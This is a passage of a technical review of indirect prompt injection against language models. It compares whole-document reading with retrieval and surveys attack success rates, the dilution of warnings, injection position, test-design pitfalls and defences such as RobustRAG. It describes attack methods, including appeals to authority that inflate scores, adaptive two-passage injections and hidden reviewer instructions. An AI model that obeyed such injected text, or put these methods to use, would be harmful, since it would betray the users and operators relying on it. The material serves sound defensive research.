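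Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PISanitizer* that defences generally work poorly on long inputs because the injected instruction is a small part of the text. *LongGuard* (2026) supports this for separate models that screen text for unsafe content. These models missed more unsafe content in long inputs, mainly because it made up a smaller share of the input. But if a screening model overlooks an instruction, we can conclude little about whether the main model will overlook it too.

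### Why a small share can still have a large influence

Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one a model writes. In a simplified version with a single attention step, the weight of token i is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is a score that the model computes for the token and the sum runs over all tokens in the input. The weights add up to 1, so every harmless token added to the input takes a little weight from the others. But an instruction can have far more weight than its length suggests. Geng and colleagues base their own defence on the observation that when a model follows an instruction, the tokens of that instruction receive high attention weights.

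Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer has written a 40-token warning, the injection is 200 tokens long, and each token in either one gets 50 times the weight of an ordinary token. In an input of five retrieved chunks, the injection gets 70% of the total weight and the warning gets 14%. In the whole contract, the injection gets 42% and the warning gets 8%. Both shares are smaller, but the injection still has five times the weight of the warning.

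In this simple model, extra text reduces the attention on the warning and the injection by the same proportion, so the balance between them doesn't change. The warning loses more than the injection only if its score also falls, perhaps because it is now further from the end of the input, where the answer begins. Real models combine many attention steps across many layers, so we can't predict their behaviour from this example, but it suggests that distance may matter as much as the amount of text.

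### Models without a defence

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, ran the cleanest test of the claim that a long document weakens injected text. They started from 694 questions, each with a short passage that contained the answer and an injected instruction to do something unrelated, such as writing an advertisement. For each question, they kept the sentence with the answer and had GPT-5.4-mini write 1,500 to 2,000 words of new text on the same topic before it and another 1,500 to 2,000 after it. The long versions average 4,032 words, or 4,927 tokens. Earlier tests of this kind used passages of 100 to 300 words, so the injected text's share of the input is less than a tenth of what it was in those tests.

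Three open models followed the injected instructions about as often in the long version as in the short one. Averaged over five handwritten types of attack, the success rate went from 87.2% to 87.4% on Llama 3.2 3B, from 70.5% to 75.5% on Llama 3.1 70B, and from 76.5% to 73.5% on Qwen3 30B. On the 70B model, all five types succeeded more often in the long version. The largest rise, from 43% to 58%, was for an attack that uses formatting characters to set the instruction apart from the surrounding text. On the Qwen model, four of the five succeeded less often, by one to seven points. If models overlooked an instruction simply because it made up a small share of the input, the success rate should have fallen clearly on all three.

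These long versions are still less than half as long as the contract. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used documents of several thousand to tens of thousands of tokens. They had GPT-5 generate 100 cases for each of four tasks: reviewing a research paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change, and summarising an email thread. The attacker wanted a score of 8 or 9 out of 9 for the paper, a place on the shortlist, approval for the code, or a particular link in the summary. The researchers tried six handwritten attacks on eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

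On Llama 3.1 8B, all six attacks succeeded every time in the papers and résumés. The most effective attack overall was a passage that claimed to come from someone in charge, such as the conference organisers, and gave reasons for the result the attacker wanted. It succeeded in 70% of the email threads and 87% of the code reviews, while plainer attacks succeeded in 20% to 34%. Wording made an even larger difference on GPT-4o, which shortlisted 5% of the candidates with no injection, 12% with a bare instruction and 76% with the appeal to authority. A model may therefore ignore a blunt command in a long document because of how it is worded, rather than because the model failed to detect it.

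The appeal to authority also worked on two newer models. Averaged over the four tasks, it succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B. Without injected text, these models gave the result the attacker wanted 8% and 10% of the time, so almost all of the effect came from the injection.

There is weak evidence that a longer document can slightly weaken injected text. In *Where You Inject Matters*, a 2026 study of AI agents that included work on program code, GPT-5.4 followed injected text slightly less often in longer files. The correlation was −0.34 across 15 files (p = 0.22), so it could easily be due to chance.

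Some apparent examples of dilution have other causes. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) put injected text at different points in a five-turn task. The attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% when the text came in the first turn to zero when it came in the fifth. This was partly because the agent sometimes finished before it reached the injected text. The study counts these cases separately from those in which the model read the text and didn't obey.

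Tests on real web pages have a similar problem. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that attacks succeeded less often when models received a page's full HTML code, which is longer than its visible text. Small models in particular often produced no usable answer from the long input. The HTML also contains signs that a passage is hidden from human readers, which may make a model less likely to follow instructions in it. Both effects could lower the success rate without the surrounding text weakening the injected instruction.

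### Warnings and repeated instructions

Phan and colleagues also tested four simple defences that change the wording or layout of the input. The first adds a reminder before the document not to follow instructions in it, and the second warns the model about malicious content. The third marks the document's text with special characters so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. The fourth repeats the user's question after the document. The table shows the average attack success rate in the short version, then in the long one.

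| Defence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% → 87.4% | 70.5% → 75.5% | 76.5% → 73.5% |
| Reminder | 89.8% → 85.5% | 43.1% → 81.4% | 70.5% → 71.4% |
| Warning about malicious content | 85.9% → 87.5% | 51.1% → 80.4% | 64.7% → 59.2% |
| Marked text | 74.4% → 61.8% | 56.6% → 58.0% | 61.2% → 52.2% |
| Repeated question | 61.6% → 52.2% | 29.4% → 25.5% | 32.6% → 27.7% |

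The reminder and the warning protected the 70B model fairly well in the short version but not at all in the long one. Of the three models tested, only this one fits the researchers' explanation that longer text dilutes such warnings. Neither had any effect on the smallest model even in the short version, so longer text could not weaken them. On the Qwen model, the warning about malicious content lowered the attack success rate by 12 points in the short version and 14 in the long one.

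Dilution of the warning can't fully explain that collapse either. A warning that no longer has any effect should leave the model as vulnerable as it is without one. In the long version, a plain injected instruction succeeded against the 70B model 38% of the time without the warning and 55% of the time with it. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports a similar result for jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers from a model. A protective instruction from the developer worked well in short inputs, but as the researchers added harmless text, the model eventually became easier to jailbreak than it was without the instruction. Perhaps mentioning forbidden instructions draws the model's attention to them, but neither study tests this.

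Repeating the question worked much better, with slightly better results in the long version on all three models. A question at the end of the input stays next to the answer however long the document is, while a reminder at the start gets further away. This fits the idea that distance matters more than the amount of text. But the two defences also differ in content, since the reminder forbids something and the repeated question asks for something.

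Whether an instruction requires or forbids something may matter too. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether models still followed standing instructions after 5 to 25 turns of conversation. In three of the four models with detailed results, an instruction not to use bullet points lost its effect as the conversation went on, but the models almost always followed an instruction to begin with a status label. The fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, followed both throughout.

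The same study compared added tool descriptions with neutral text of the same length. In the two models tested this way, the content of the descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the loss, and their length for the rest. Harmless text may therefore weaken a warning more if it contains instructions of its own. A contract might do more damage than an encyclopedia article because it is full of obligations and prohibitions, but none of these studies compared the two.

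A repeated question is also less reliable against an adaptive attacker. Phan and colleagues designed an attack to get past their own filter. It placed two injected passages at opposite ends of the document, each disguised as part of the topic. On the 70B model with the repeated question, the attack succeeded 16% of the time in the short version and 40% in the long one. Without a defence, it succeeded 90% and 99% of the time, so the repeated question still prevented most attacks. The reminder reduced the success rate to 61% in the short version but only to 98% in the long one.

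In Liu and colleagues' tests, repeating the instruction hardly helped. Even with this defence, the success rate of the appeal to authority ranged from 92% to 100% across the four tasks. This is probably because the attacker wanted a high score, which a model can give while still reviewing the paper as instructed. Repeating the user's question is more useful against an injected request for an advertisement, because it reminds the model to do something else. In the supplier's contract, the injected text is an instruction to describe the liability terms as standard. A model can do that in a summary, so repeating the request to summarise the contract wouldn't contradict it.

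### A trained defence that worked only on short papers

The clearest sign that length can defeat a defence comes from a test in which Liu and colleagues varied the amount of harmless text. They kept the paper, attack and model the same, and gave the model either the abstract, the abstract and two sections, or the full paper, adjusting the request slightly so that the model would judge only the parts it had.

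MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The attack never succeeded against it with the abstract alone, but the reported success rate was 2% with the abstract and two more sections, and 78% with the full paper. Against PromptLocate, which tries to find and remove the injected passage before the model reads the document, the rate rose from 13% to 19% and then to 45%. Without a defence, the rate was 92% for the abstract and 98% for the full paper.

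The study's figures for the full paper all equal the averages over the four tasks in its main results, so the researchers seem to have compared short papers with a mixture of papers, résumés, emails and code. In the main results, the figures for paper review alone are 100% for MetaSecAlign and 56% for PromptLocate. If those are the right figures, both defences lost even more than the study reports.

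This result fits the second claim, but "forgetting a warning" describes it too narrowly. MetaSecAlign's resistance comes from training, so there was no added warning for the paper to dilute. The input does label the trusted instruction and the untrusted document as separate parts, and in a full paper the label may be thousands of tokens away from the injected text. The defence may also have had too little training on long documents. Liu and colleagues say their test doesn't identify the mechanism, but they name dilution of the defence and the positions of the two instructions as plausible causes, which could also act together.

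Nearly all of the failure came between the abstract with two sections and the full paper, since going from 0% to 2% in a sample of about 100 papers is no real change. A developer who tested this defence on extracts of increasing length could have stopped just before it failed.

Length doesn't explain every failure in the study. Liu and colleagues compare their results with those from three older sets of tests, which mostly use short inputs. SecInfer, a defence that generates several answers by different lines of reasoning, kept attack success at or below 1% in the older tests, but success averaged 91% on the long documents. In the length test, the attack succeeded 92% of the time against SecInfer even when the model received only the abstract, so the different task or attack must have caused most of the gap. The researchers describe the attack as the same in all the sets, but their long-document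 figures match those for the more persuasive appeal to authority.

On the other tasks, the trained model kept some of its protection. The attack succeeded in 40% of the email threads and 71% of the code reviews. The study compares these with undefended rates of 97% and 94%, but those rates match its earlier results for Qwen3-8B. Its earlier results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model MetaSecAlign is based on, were 70% and 87%, so the training probably helped less than the comparison suggests.

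A defence like this one changes the comparison between retrieval and whole-document reading. The worked example near the start assumed that the model obeys half of all delivered injections, whether it reads five chunks or the whole contract. If it instead obeyed 2% of them in a short input and 78% in a full document, the two risks would be much further apart. With the same invented chance of delivery, 0.9 × 0.2, an attack through retrieval would succeed with probability 0.0036, or about once in 280 attempts. An attack through the whole document would succeed 78% of the time. Retrieval would then protect the system in two ways, by filtering out most injected text and by keeping the input short enough for the defence to work. Retrieved chunks differ from the opening of a paper, though, so a developer would have to check whether the low rate still applies.

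### The position of the injected text

An attacker who can edit a document can choose where to put the injected text. Liu and colleagues placed the appeal to authority near the beginning, in the middle or near the end of each document, and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with no defences.

| Task | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
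| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

The researchers conclude that later positions are consistently better for the attacker, but only the code reviews show a large difference. Position made no difference for the résumés, and with 100 cases per task, the gap for the emails could be due to chance. Injected text worked as well in the middle as at the end in all the tasks, so it doesn't need to be close to the answer. For code, the beginning may be a poor place for reasons unrelated to length. For instance, a message from a senior engineer could look out of place in the first line of a file.

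Other models respond differently to position. In a technical report from the Wharton business school on AI systems that grade papers, Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable of the reasoning models tested, particularly with longer papers. Injected text at the beginning or in the middle of these longer papers changed its results by more than 10 percentage points, while text at the end had no effect. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model, showed the largest effect when a wordy injection came at the end.

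A developer therefore can't protect a system by checking only the last pages of a document, or by assuming that injected text at the start will lose its effect. Splitting the contract into chunks also changes where its text appears in the model's input. A passage from the middle of page 15 may come first if the search ranks its chunk highest, and for a model like Gemini 3 Pro, injected text could work as well there as anywhere else.

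### Newer models and much longer inputs

The choice of model can matter far more than the length of the input. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) tested injected text on AI agents doing long, multi-step tasks. The attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs with GPT-4o, one of 90 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of 90 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This shows that a model can resist injected text even in a long task. However, the study didn't vary length separately, and zero successes in 90 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of about 3%.

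This does not show that recent models are safe with long documents. The 61% success rate on GPT-5.6 came from a persuasive passage that supported the task the model was already doing. A model that gives a paper too high a score is still doing the job it was given, though badly. The attacks in the agent study may have been easier to recognise because they called for actions the user never requested, such as sending an email on a stranger's orders.

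None of these studies isolates the effect of length on injected text in inputs above 50,000 tokens, although current models accept about a million. The closest evidence concerns harmful requests from users. *Context Length Is a Security Boundary, Not Just a Cost Line* (2026), a blog post, summarises research on agents with very long inputs. As the input grew, one model's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from about 5% to 40%, while another's fell from 80% to 10%. The models' behaviour changed severely well before 100,000 tokens.

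This is a second-hand account, and refusing a user's request is different from ignoring an instruction in a document. A model can also refuse more often because a long input confuses it. But the two models moved in opposite directions, so a compliance rate measured on a 12,000-token contract may be too high or too low for a 500,000-token case file. A developer can't know which without testing the model at the longer length.

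## How the way of reading misleads security tests

A common way to test an assistant is to put injected instructions into documents, ask questions about them, and count how often the attack works. For a product that reads whole documents, this count measures how often the model follows the injected instructions, but for one that retrieves chunks, it also depends on whether the splitter and the search deliver those instructions to the model. Testers who overlook this credit the model for attacks that failed because of the splitter or the search.

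Suppose a company is choosing between two assistants. Product A gives its model whole documents, and the model obeys 40% of the injections. Product B retrieves chunks, so only 30% of the injections reach its model, which obeys 80% of those it receives. Its attack success rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. Product B looks safer, although its model is twice as likely to obey an injection it receives. If each model complies at the same rate however it receives the text, swapping the reading methods reverses the result.

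| | Whole documents | Retrieval that delivers 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, obeys 40% | 40% | 12% |
| Model B, obeys 80% | 80% | 24% |

The 24% figure is correct for product B with those documents and questions, and a company that uses the product in just that way can rely on it. But it is a mistake to treat the figure as a property of the model, because if the company later uses model B in a tool that summarises whole contracts, the attack success rate will be 80%.

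Tests of defences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose product B's developer adds a warning about injected text and, in the same release, passes fewer chunks to the model. The attack success rate falls from 24% to 8%. If the share of attacks reaching the model also fell from 30% to 10%, the model still follows 80% of the injected instructions it receives, so the warning had no effect.

### What a test without successes can prove

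Retrieval also makes a clean test result less informative. If an attack never succeeds in n independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 attempts, the limit is 3.0%. But if only 30 of the 100 injections reached the model, the test measures compliance in only 30 cases, and the limit for the model rises to 9.5%. In the contract example, where a blind search delivers the intact passage about 13% of the time, 100 attempts give 13 deliveries and a limit of 21%. The 3% limit still applies to the product as a whole. Testers who didn't record deliveries can't work out the limit for the model.

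Repeating a test doesn't necessarily help. With the same file, question and settings, a search will normally return the same chunks every time. The injected text may therefore reach the model in all of a hundred runs of one question or in none, and either result is only one observation of the search. To learn how often injected text reaches the model, testers have to vary the documents and the questions.

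### Attacks that failed before they reached the model

Leaving the search out of a test can also make attacks look more dangerous than they are. Earlier studies of product recommendations reported success rates of around 80% for the strongest attacks, but they always gave the model the altered product description. Yin and colleagues repeated seven such attacks with the search included.

The study used product texts from Amazon, with 200 shopping queries for a keyword search and 200 for a vector search. In the main comparison, the attacked product was the one the reranker had originally ranked last of ten, so it would not normally reach the model. The frozen test kept the ten candidates fixed and replaced that product's description with an altered one. The end-to-end test put the altered description into the index and ran the search again. An attack succeeded if the product was among the model's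 three recommendations.

On average across the seven attacks, about a fifth of the attacked products dropped out at the search stage. The success rate fell most for the simplest attack, a fixed instruction to override the task. It dropped from 41% to 12% with keyword search and from 46% to 17.5% with vector search.

In the frozen test, the reranker still chose which five of the ten candidates to pass on, so the test did not measure the model alone. The table shows the number of successes divided by the number of attacked products that reached the model, calculated from the published figures with the two searches combined.

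| Attack | Reached the model, frozen → end-to-end | Recommended, frozen → end-to-end | Recommended, of those that reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 69.3% → 20.5% | 43.5% → 14.8% | 63% → 72% |
| CORE-Review | 65.5% → 61.3% | 55.0% → 46.8% | 84% → 76% |
| CORE-Reason | 62.5% → 67.5% | 49.5% → 53.5% | 79% → 79% |
| TAP | 60.0% → 43.0% | 56.8% → 40.3% | 95% → 94% |
| Three gradient-based attacks | 5.3% → 3.7% | 1.8% → 1.3% | 33% → 34% |

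For the fixed instruction, the attack's success rate fell from 43.5% in the frozen test to 14.8% in the end-to-end test. The whole drop came from the search and the reranker, which passed fewer attacked products to the model. The model did not resist any better, since it recommended 72% of the attacked products it received end to end, compared with 63% in the frozen test. That rise could be due to chance, because only 82 attacked products reached the model end to end. Someone who saw only the overall success rates might wrongly conclude that the model had become more robust.

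CORE-Reason did better with the real search than without it. In this attack, a language model rewrites the injected text over several rounds. The result tends to repeat the user's query, which helps the search find it. A frozen test underestimates such an attack. CORE-Review and TAP, which also use a language model to improve the text, kept most of their success with the real search.

The three gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to find effective strings of tokens. None got above 2.5% even in the frozen test, though Yin and colleagues describe them as collapsing in the full pipeline. The reranker left the attacks' products out of about 95% of inputs even when the ten candidates were fixed, so the search explains little of their failure.

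Even the last column is not a true compliance rate. The model received five products and recommended three, so a product chosen at random would be recommended 60% of the time without any attack. The fixed instruction did only slightly better than that, while TAP did far better. A proper baseline would put the unaltered product among the same five, but in the study's baseline that product was ranked tenth and never reached the model.

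How much a search filters out also depends on where the document ranked before the attack. Among the altered product descriptions, 88.5% stayed in the ten candidates when the product had originally ranked sixth, compared with 79.9% when it had ranked tenth. A contract that is the best match for a question can fall further before it drops out. The product texts were also short, with only a title and bullet points, and the system never split them into chunks. One small model, Qwen3-8B, did both the reranking and the recommending. The study shows that the two kinds of test can give very different results, but we can't use its percentages to estimate how much retrieval protects a collection of contracts.

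Selection affects both which texts reach the model and their order. Yin and colleagues moved the attacked product between sixth and tenth place in an otherwise fixed list. The reranker was more likely to favour the product in tenth place, whereas the model was more likely to recommend it in sixth. Two tests can therefore give different results for the same passage because they put it in different places.

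### A filter with nothing to prevent

Zhou and colleagues' filter scores each search result for risk based on its relevance to the question, signs of search manipulation such as repeated keywords, and wording that resembles an instruction. It withholds results that score above a threshold and moves the next ones up. With keyword search, this cut the share of hostile pages in the top ten from 94% to 16%, with almost no loss in the quality of ordinary results.

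In the follow-up with 104 cases, the filter left only 21 of the hostile pages in the model's input. But the researchers had found no confirmed attacks even without the filter, and they say they can't estimate its effect on attack success.

Removing 80% of the hostile pages prevents 80% of the successful attacks only if the model is equally likely to follow the pages the filter catches and the ones it misses. If the model would follow only the 21 pages that got through, the filter would prevent no attacks. There is some reason to worry about this, because requests that resemble ordinary ones may be hard for both the filter and the model to detect. With a search that combined keywords and vectors, the filter still let through half of the injected requests for sentiment analysis, which were worded like questions, and 48% of the conversational ones.

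If the 104 cases were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.8%. Counting the four unresolved cases as successes raises that limit to about 9%. The models had only three or four billion parameters and answered just 38% to 52% of the ordinary questions correctly, so they may have been unable to carry out some of the injected tasks. Preliminary labels counted five answers as successes, but those answers did not contain the cipher text that the injection asked for, which a more capable model might have produced.

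Zhou and colleagues fixed the hostile pages before the final evaluation, so no attacker adjusted them to the filter. Other researchers can't rerun the tests because the original records and trained filter are not available.

### Which wrong answers count as attacks

Testers also need to know what the system would have answered without the attack. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) recorded four answers to each question, using a clean and a poisoned collection, each with the defence off and on. They kept the question, the attacker's chosen answer and the model the same. The study covers false passages, not injected instructions, but the method works for both.

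The main tests used 100 questions from each of two public sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The system gave Llama 3 8B the five highest-ranked passages, and a reply counted as a success for the attacker if it contained the attacker's chosen answer. With one poisoned passage per question on HotpotQA, 60 of the 100 replies contained that answer. But so did 17 replies from the clean collection, because the model sometimes made the same mistake on its own. The poisoned collection had changed the outcome for only 46 of those 60 questions.

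Any comparison between whole documents and retrieved chunks should include a clean version of each test, without the injected instruction, because the two methods also lead to different ordinary errors. If a contract describes most of its liability terms as standard, an assistant may give that answer without following the injected instruction. Without the clean version, the count of successful attacks includes these cases.

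TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious passages and tries to resolve contradictions, prevented 20 of the 60 successful attacks. But with TrustRAG in place, the attack also succeeded on 20 questions where it had previously failed, so the total was still 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would make it look as if the defence had reduced successes by a third. With five poisoned passages per question, TrustRAG prevented 65 successes and introduced one, which reduced the total from 96 to 32.

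Part of the problem was that the automatic check looked for the attacker's claim in the answer, so it also counted answers that mentioned the claim only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers in which TrustRAG had changed the result. They confirmed 16 of the 20 attacks that TrustRAG appeared to have prevented, but only six of the 20 it appeared to have introduced. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer while doubting or rejecting it.

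Another language model then judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim. By this measure, TrustRAG reduced the number of successful attacks on HotpotQA from 35 to 11, although the word check had shown no change. On Natural Questions, the word check and the judge ranked the defences differently. The word check counted 46 successful attacks with TrustRAG and 42 with KeywordAgg, which answers from separate passages and combines the results. The judge counted seven with TrustRAG and 20 with KeywordAgg.

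The judge was not fully reliable. In a human check of 95 answers with a defined false claim, it gave no clear verdict on 26 and agreed with the human reader on 64 of the other 69. On HotpotQA, it also gave no clear verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to ordinary questions were correct, so vague answers may explain part of the defence's low score. Still, under both scoring methods, an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence made the system more vulnerable on HotpotQA, with successful attacks rising from 35 to 61 by the judge's count.

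To check what had caused a false answer, the researchers removed the poisoned passages from the input and ran the model again. On Natural Questions with five poisoned passages, the attack had changed the outcome for 90 questions. The false answer disappeared in 87 of them when the passages were removed. Testers can run the same check on whole documents by deleting only the injected text from the contract.

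The number of hostile passages retrieved together can also determine whether a defence works. Two detectors looked for unusual patterns in the search scores of the five retrieved passages. On HotpotQA, they caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks when each question had one poisoned passage, but none of the 96 when each had five, probably because a hostile passage no longer stood out from the others. A system that reads documents whole has no passage scores for such detectors to check, so these results don't apply to it.

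### Tests of real applications

Some tests cover less of a product than their descriptions suggest. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for "37 real-world applications". Thirty of these are sets of developer instructions for GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can publish, and seven are standard laboratory tasks. The researchers ran the instructions on models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini. They did not attack any published application, to avoid harming real services, and they left out tools to study the model's response alone.

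This makes it a frozen-context test, so the results don't show whether a real application would have delivered the injected text. That is an advantage for studying compliance. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded 32% of the time with the published instructions and 12% with the laboratory tasks, and the gap can't be due to the search. Cui and colleagues think broad instructions make it easier for an injected task to pass as something the user wants. Simple injections also succeeded more often than elaborate ones (40% compared with 25%), which supports the worry that harmless-looking requests can get past a filter.

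One defence shows that a model can fail to read text even when it is in the input. The defence encodes outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. On Llama 3, this reduced the attack success rate from about 30% to 0.08%, the lowest of any defence tested. But the model often couldn't decode the text and gave meaningless answers. The defence stopped the attacks largely by making the document unreadable, yet a test that measures only attack success would rank it first.

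Tests of commercial chatbots have the opposite difficulty, because outsiders see only the answer. In *IntraGuard*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) used injected text for a benign purpose, hiding instructions in academic manuscripts so that a reviewer who uploaded one to a chatbot would get a refusal, a warning or a review with a telltale phrase. They tested seven chatbot settings without knowing how any of them processed the files. The hidden instructions worked in 76% of cases when the aim was a refusal or warning, and in 84% when it was a telltale phrase.

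At least 84% of the hidden phrases in that test must have reached the model in usable form, because an instruction can't work unless the model receives it. The other 16% are harder to interpret. According to Ma and colleagues, chatbots commonly extract the text from a PDF, cut off the end of very long documents, remove repeated text, divide the rest into chunks and search them. The instruction could have been lost at any of these steps, or the model could have read it and ignored it. A conference that wants to improve the method would need to know which, because moving the instruction elsewhere in the file can't help if the model is refusing to follow it.

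### Products that change how they read

A tester may not know which method a product is using, because several products choose automatically. Claude's projects, in which users collect files for repeated use, normally place the files in the context window. According to Anthropic's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects* (2026), a project switches to retrieval when its contents approach the limit of that window, and can switch back if they shrink. Users can't choose the method, but an indicator shows when retrieval is on.

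A company might test a project with five contracts and find that an attack using injected text in one of them often works. If it then adds a hundred more contracts of the same length, the files total over 1.2 million tokens and the project switches to retrieval. Retrieval may then never return the injected text, even for the same question about the same contract. The model has not changed, and deleting the extra files could make the attack work again.

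ChatGPT Enterprise combines the two methods. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, it places up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded documents in the context window, and it also indexes all the text for search and adds relevant chunks for each question. The supplier's 12,000-token contract would therefore reach the model whole, and the injected passage might arrive a second time as a search result. If a single document exceeds the limit, only its first 110,000 tokens go directly into the context window and the rest is available only through search, according to an OpenAI help page that a user quotes in the company's forum thread *Knowledge file upload limitations*.

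These rules could easily spoil an experiment on document length. Suppose testers place an injection in the middle of a document and keep adding harmless text on both sides. Up to 220,000 tokens, the middle falls within the first 110,000 tokens and the model always receives the injection. Beyond that length, the injection is only in the search index. If the attack success rate suddenly drops, the testers may think the extra text diluted the injection, when the product has stopped delivering it to the model.

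Other products have different rules. Unique's *Upload & Chat*, the manual for a business assistant, says that the software retrieves the most relevant sections of large documents instead of loading the entire file. Agents on Langdock, another business platform, preview up to 20 documents directly in the model's context, but with more than 20, they reach text documents through file lists and tools. Adding a harmless twenty-first file could therefore change the result of a security test. OpenAI also warns that the details of its system may change without notice, so the results of even a careful test may no longer apply to the current product.

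### A test that separates the causes

None of these studies gave one model the same injected document twice, once whole and once through a search, which would be the most direct way to learn what retrieval contributes. Yin and colleagues used the same altered descriptions in both of their tests, but the model received a short list of products each time. Chen and colleagues compared whole documents with chunks, but searched an index in both cases. Tests of the complete route from index to answer are recent. In January 2026, Chang and colleagues described theirs as the first for indirect prompt injection to cover both ordinary retrieval systems and agents.

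For the supplier's contract, such a test could use three conditions, with the same model, developer instructions, injected passage and questions in each:

- The model receives the whole contract.
- The model receives five chunks, and the testers make sure that one of them contains the complete passage.
- The software indexes the contract, and the real search selects the five chunks.

Without the second condition, which is easy to leave out, the test can't separate the effects. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether the model obeys less often when less text surrounds the passage. Comparing the last two shows how much the splitter and the search keep from reaching the model. Suppose the attack succeeds 50% of the time with the whole contract, 50% with the chosen chunks and 6% with the real search. The protection then comes from the passage not reaching the model, and it will disappear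 if users start asking for summaries. If the rates are 50%, 8% and 1%, the model also resists the attack much better when the input is short.

Choosing the chunks also saves a lot of work. At a delivery rate of 13%, testers would need about 770 attempts with the real search to observe 100 deliveries, but only 100 with chosen chunks. The chosen chunks should still fit the question. The real search would rarely return a passage about liability among five chunks about delivery dates, and the model might react differently to that combination.

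Each condition needs a clean version, in which 200 tokens of harmless text replace the injected passage so that the cuts fall in the same places. The contracts should be as long as those in real use, since Liu and colleagues found that tests on short documents can overrate a defence. Testers should also place the passage at many positions and use a range of questions, including a request for a summary.

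For every run, testers should save the exact input the model received. This record shows whether the passage arrived complete, in pieces or twice, and where it appeared in the input. Testers can then report how often the passage stayed whole when the document was cut, how often the search selected it and how often the model followed its instructions, with the number of cases behind each rate. They should count separately the cases in which the passage arrived in pieces and still worked.

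Outside testers usually can't see the final input that a commercial product gives its model. They can still record the date, the number and size of the files, and any sign that retrieval is on. They can also run the test well below and well above the point at which the product switches between whole documents and retrieved passages. Asking the assistant to repeat a harmless code word from the injected passage is a poor way to check whether the passage reached the model, because the question helps the search find it.

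A fair comparison must use the same injected text for both reading methods, but its results reveal little about how the system would handle an attacker who knows how it reads. A second round should therefore let the attacker prepare a separate text for each method, with the same time and number of attempts. When the model reads the whole contract, the attacker can concentrate on persuading it, but with retrieval the text must also be short enough to stay in one chunk and close enough to the question's subject to be found. If retrieval stops most attacks in the first round but few in the second, it did well in the first mainly because the injected text wasn't written to be retrieved.

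## Defences that depend on reading in pieces

Splitting a contract and retrieving only some passages can keep injected text from the model by accident. Some defences divide text on purpose, so that a hostile piece affects only part of the answer, or so that software can find it before the main model reads the rest. These defences work best on narrow questions and less well when the answer depends on several parts of a document.

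### Answering from each passage separately

An ordinary retrieval system puts all the passages it retrieves into one input, so a single hostile passage can control the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each passage separately and the software combines the answers. A hostile passage can then corrupt the answer drawn from it but not the others.

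Suppose an employee asks how many days the company has to pay its suppliers, and the search returns ten passages from different documents. One is a forged notice, which has pushed the tenth-best honest passage off the list. Of the nine honest passages, six lead the model to answer 30 days, one is out of date and leads to 60, and two don't mention a period. The forged notice can add only one vote, so 60 days can get at most two votes and any other wrong answer at most one. The attacker can't beat the six votes for 30 days, whatever the notice contains. In general, h hostile passages can't overturn a vote that the honest passages decide by a margin of more than h.

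Models word the same answer in different ways, so the software can't just count identical answers. For short answers, RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords that reach a threshold, say three answers, and asks the model to answer the question from those words alone. A forged notice can repeat "90 days" a hundred times and still add only one to the count. But if the answers from two genuine passages already contain a wrong keyword, the answer from the forged notice can bring it to the threshold.

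For longer answers, RobustRAG combines the model's predictions token by token. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token from each passage separately, and the software adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. No probability exceeds 1, so one hostile passage can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most 1. If the other passages give one token a total of 6.5 and the runner-up 1.2, the hostile passage can't reverse their order. When the gap is small, the software uses the token that the model would predict without any passages.

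These limits let the researchers prove that some answers are safe. For the keyword method, they list every set of keywords that an attacker could make the software keep, run the model on each set, and check that it always answers correctly. If more than 15 keywords are borderline, there are too many sets to check, so the researchers count the question as unprotected.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary retrieval system. In the main tests, where one of ten passages was hostile, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions, even against an attacker who knew the whole defence. They could not guarantee a correct answer to any question with the ordinary system.

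RobustRAG also resisted attacks on some of the other 62% of questions. When the researchers tried existing attacks, with both false passages and injected instructions, RobustRAG reduced the success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The 10% figure applies only to the attacks they tried, whereas the 38% also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. The researchers tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old.

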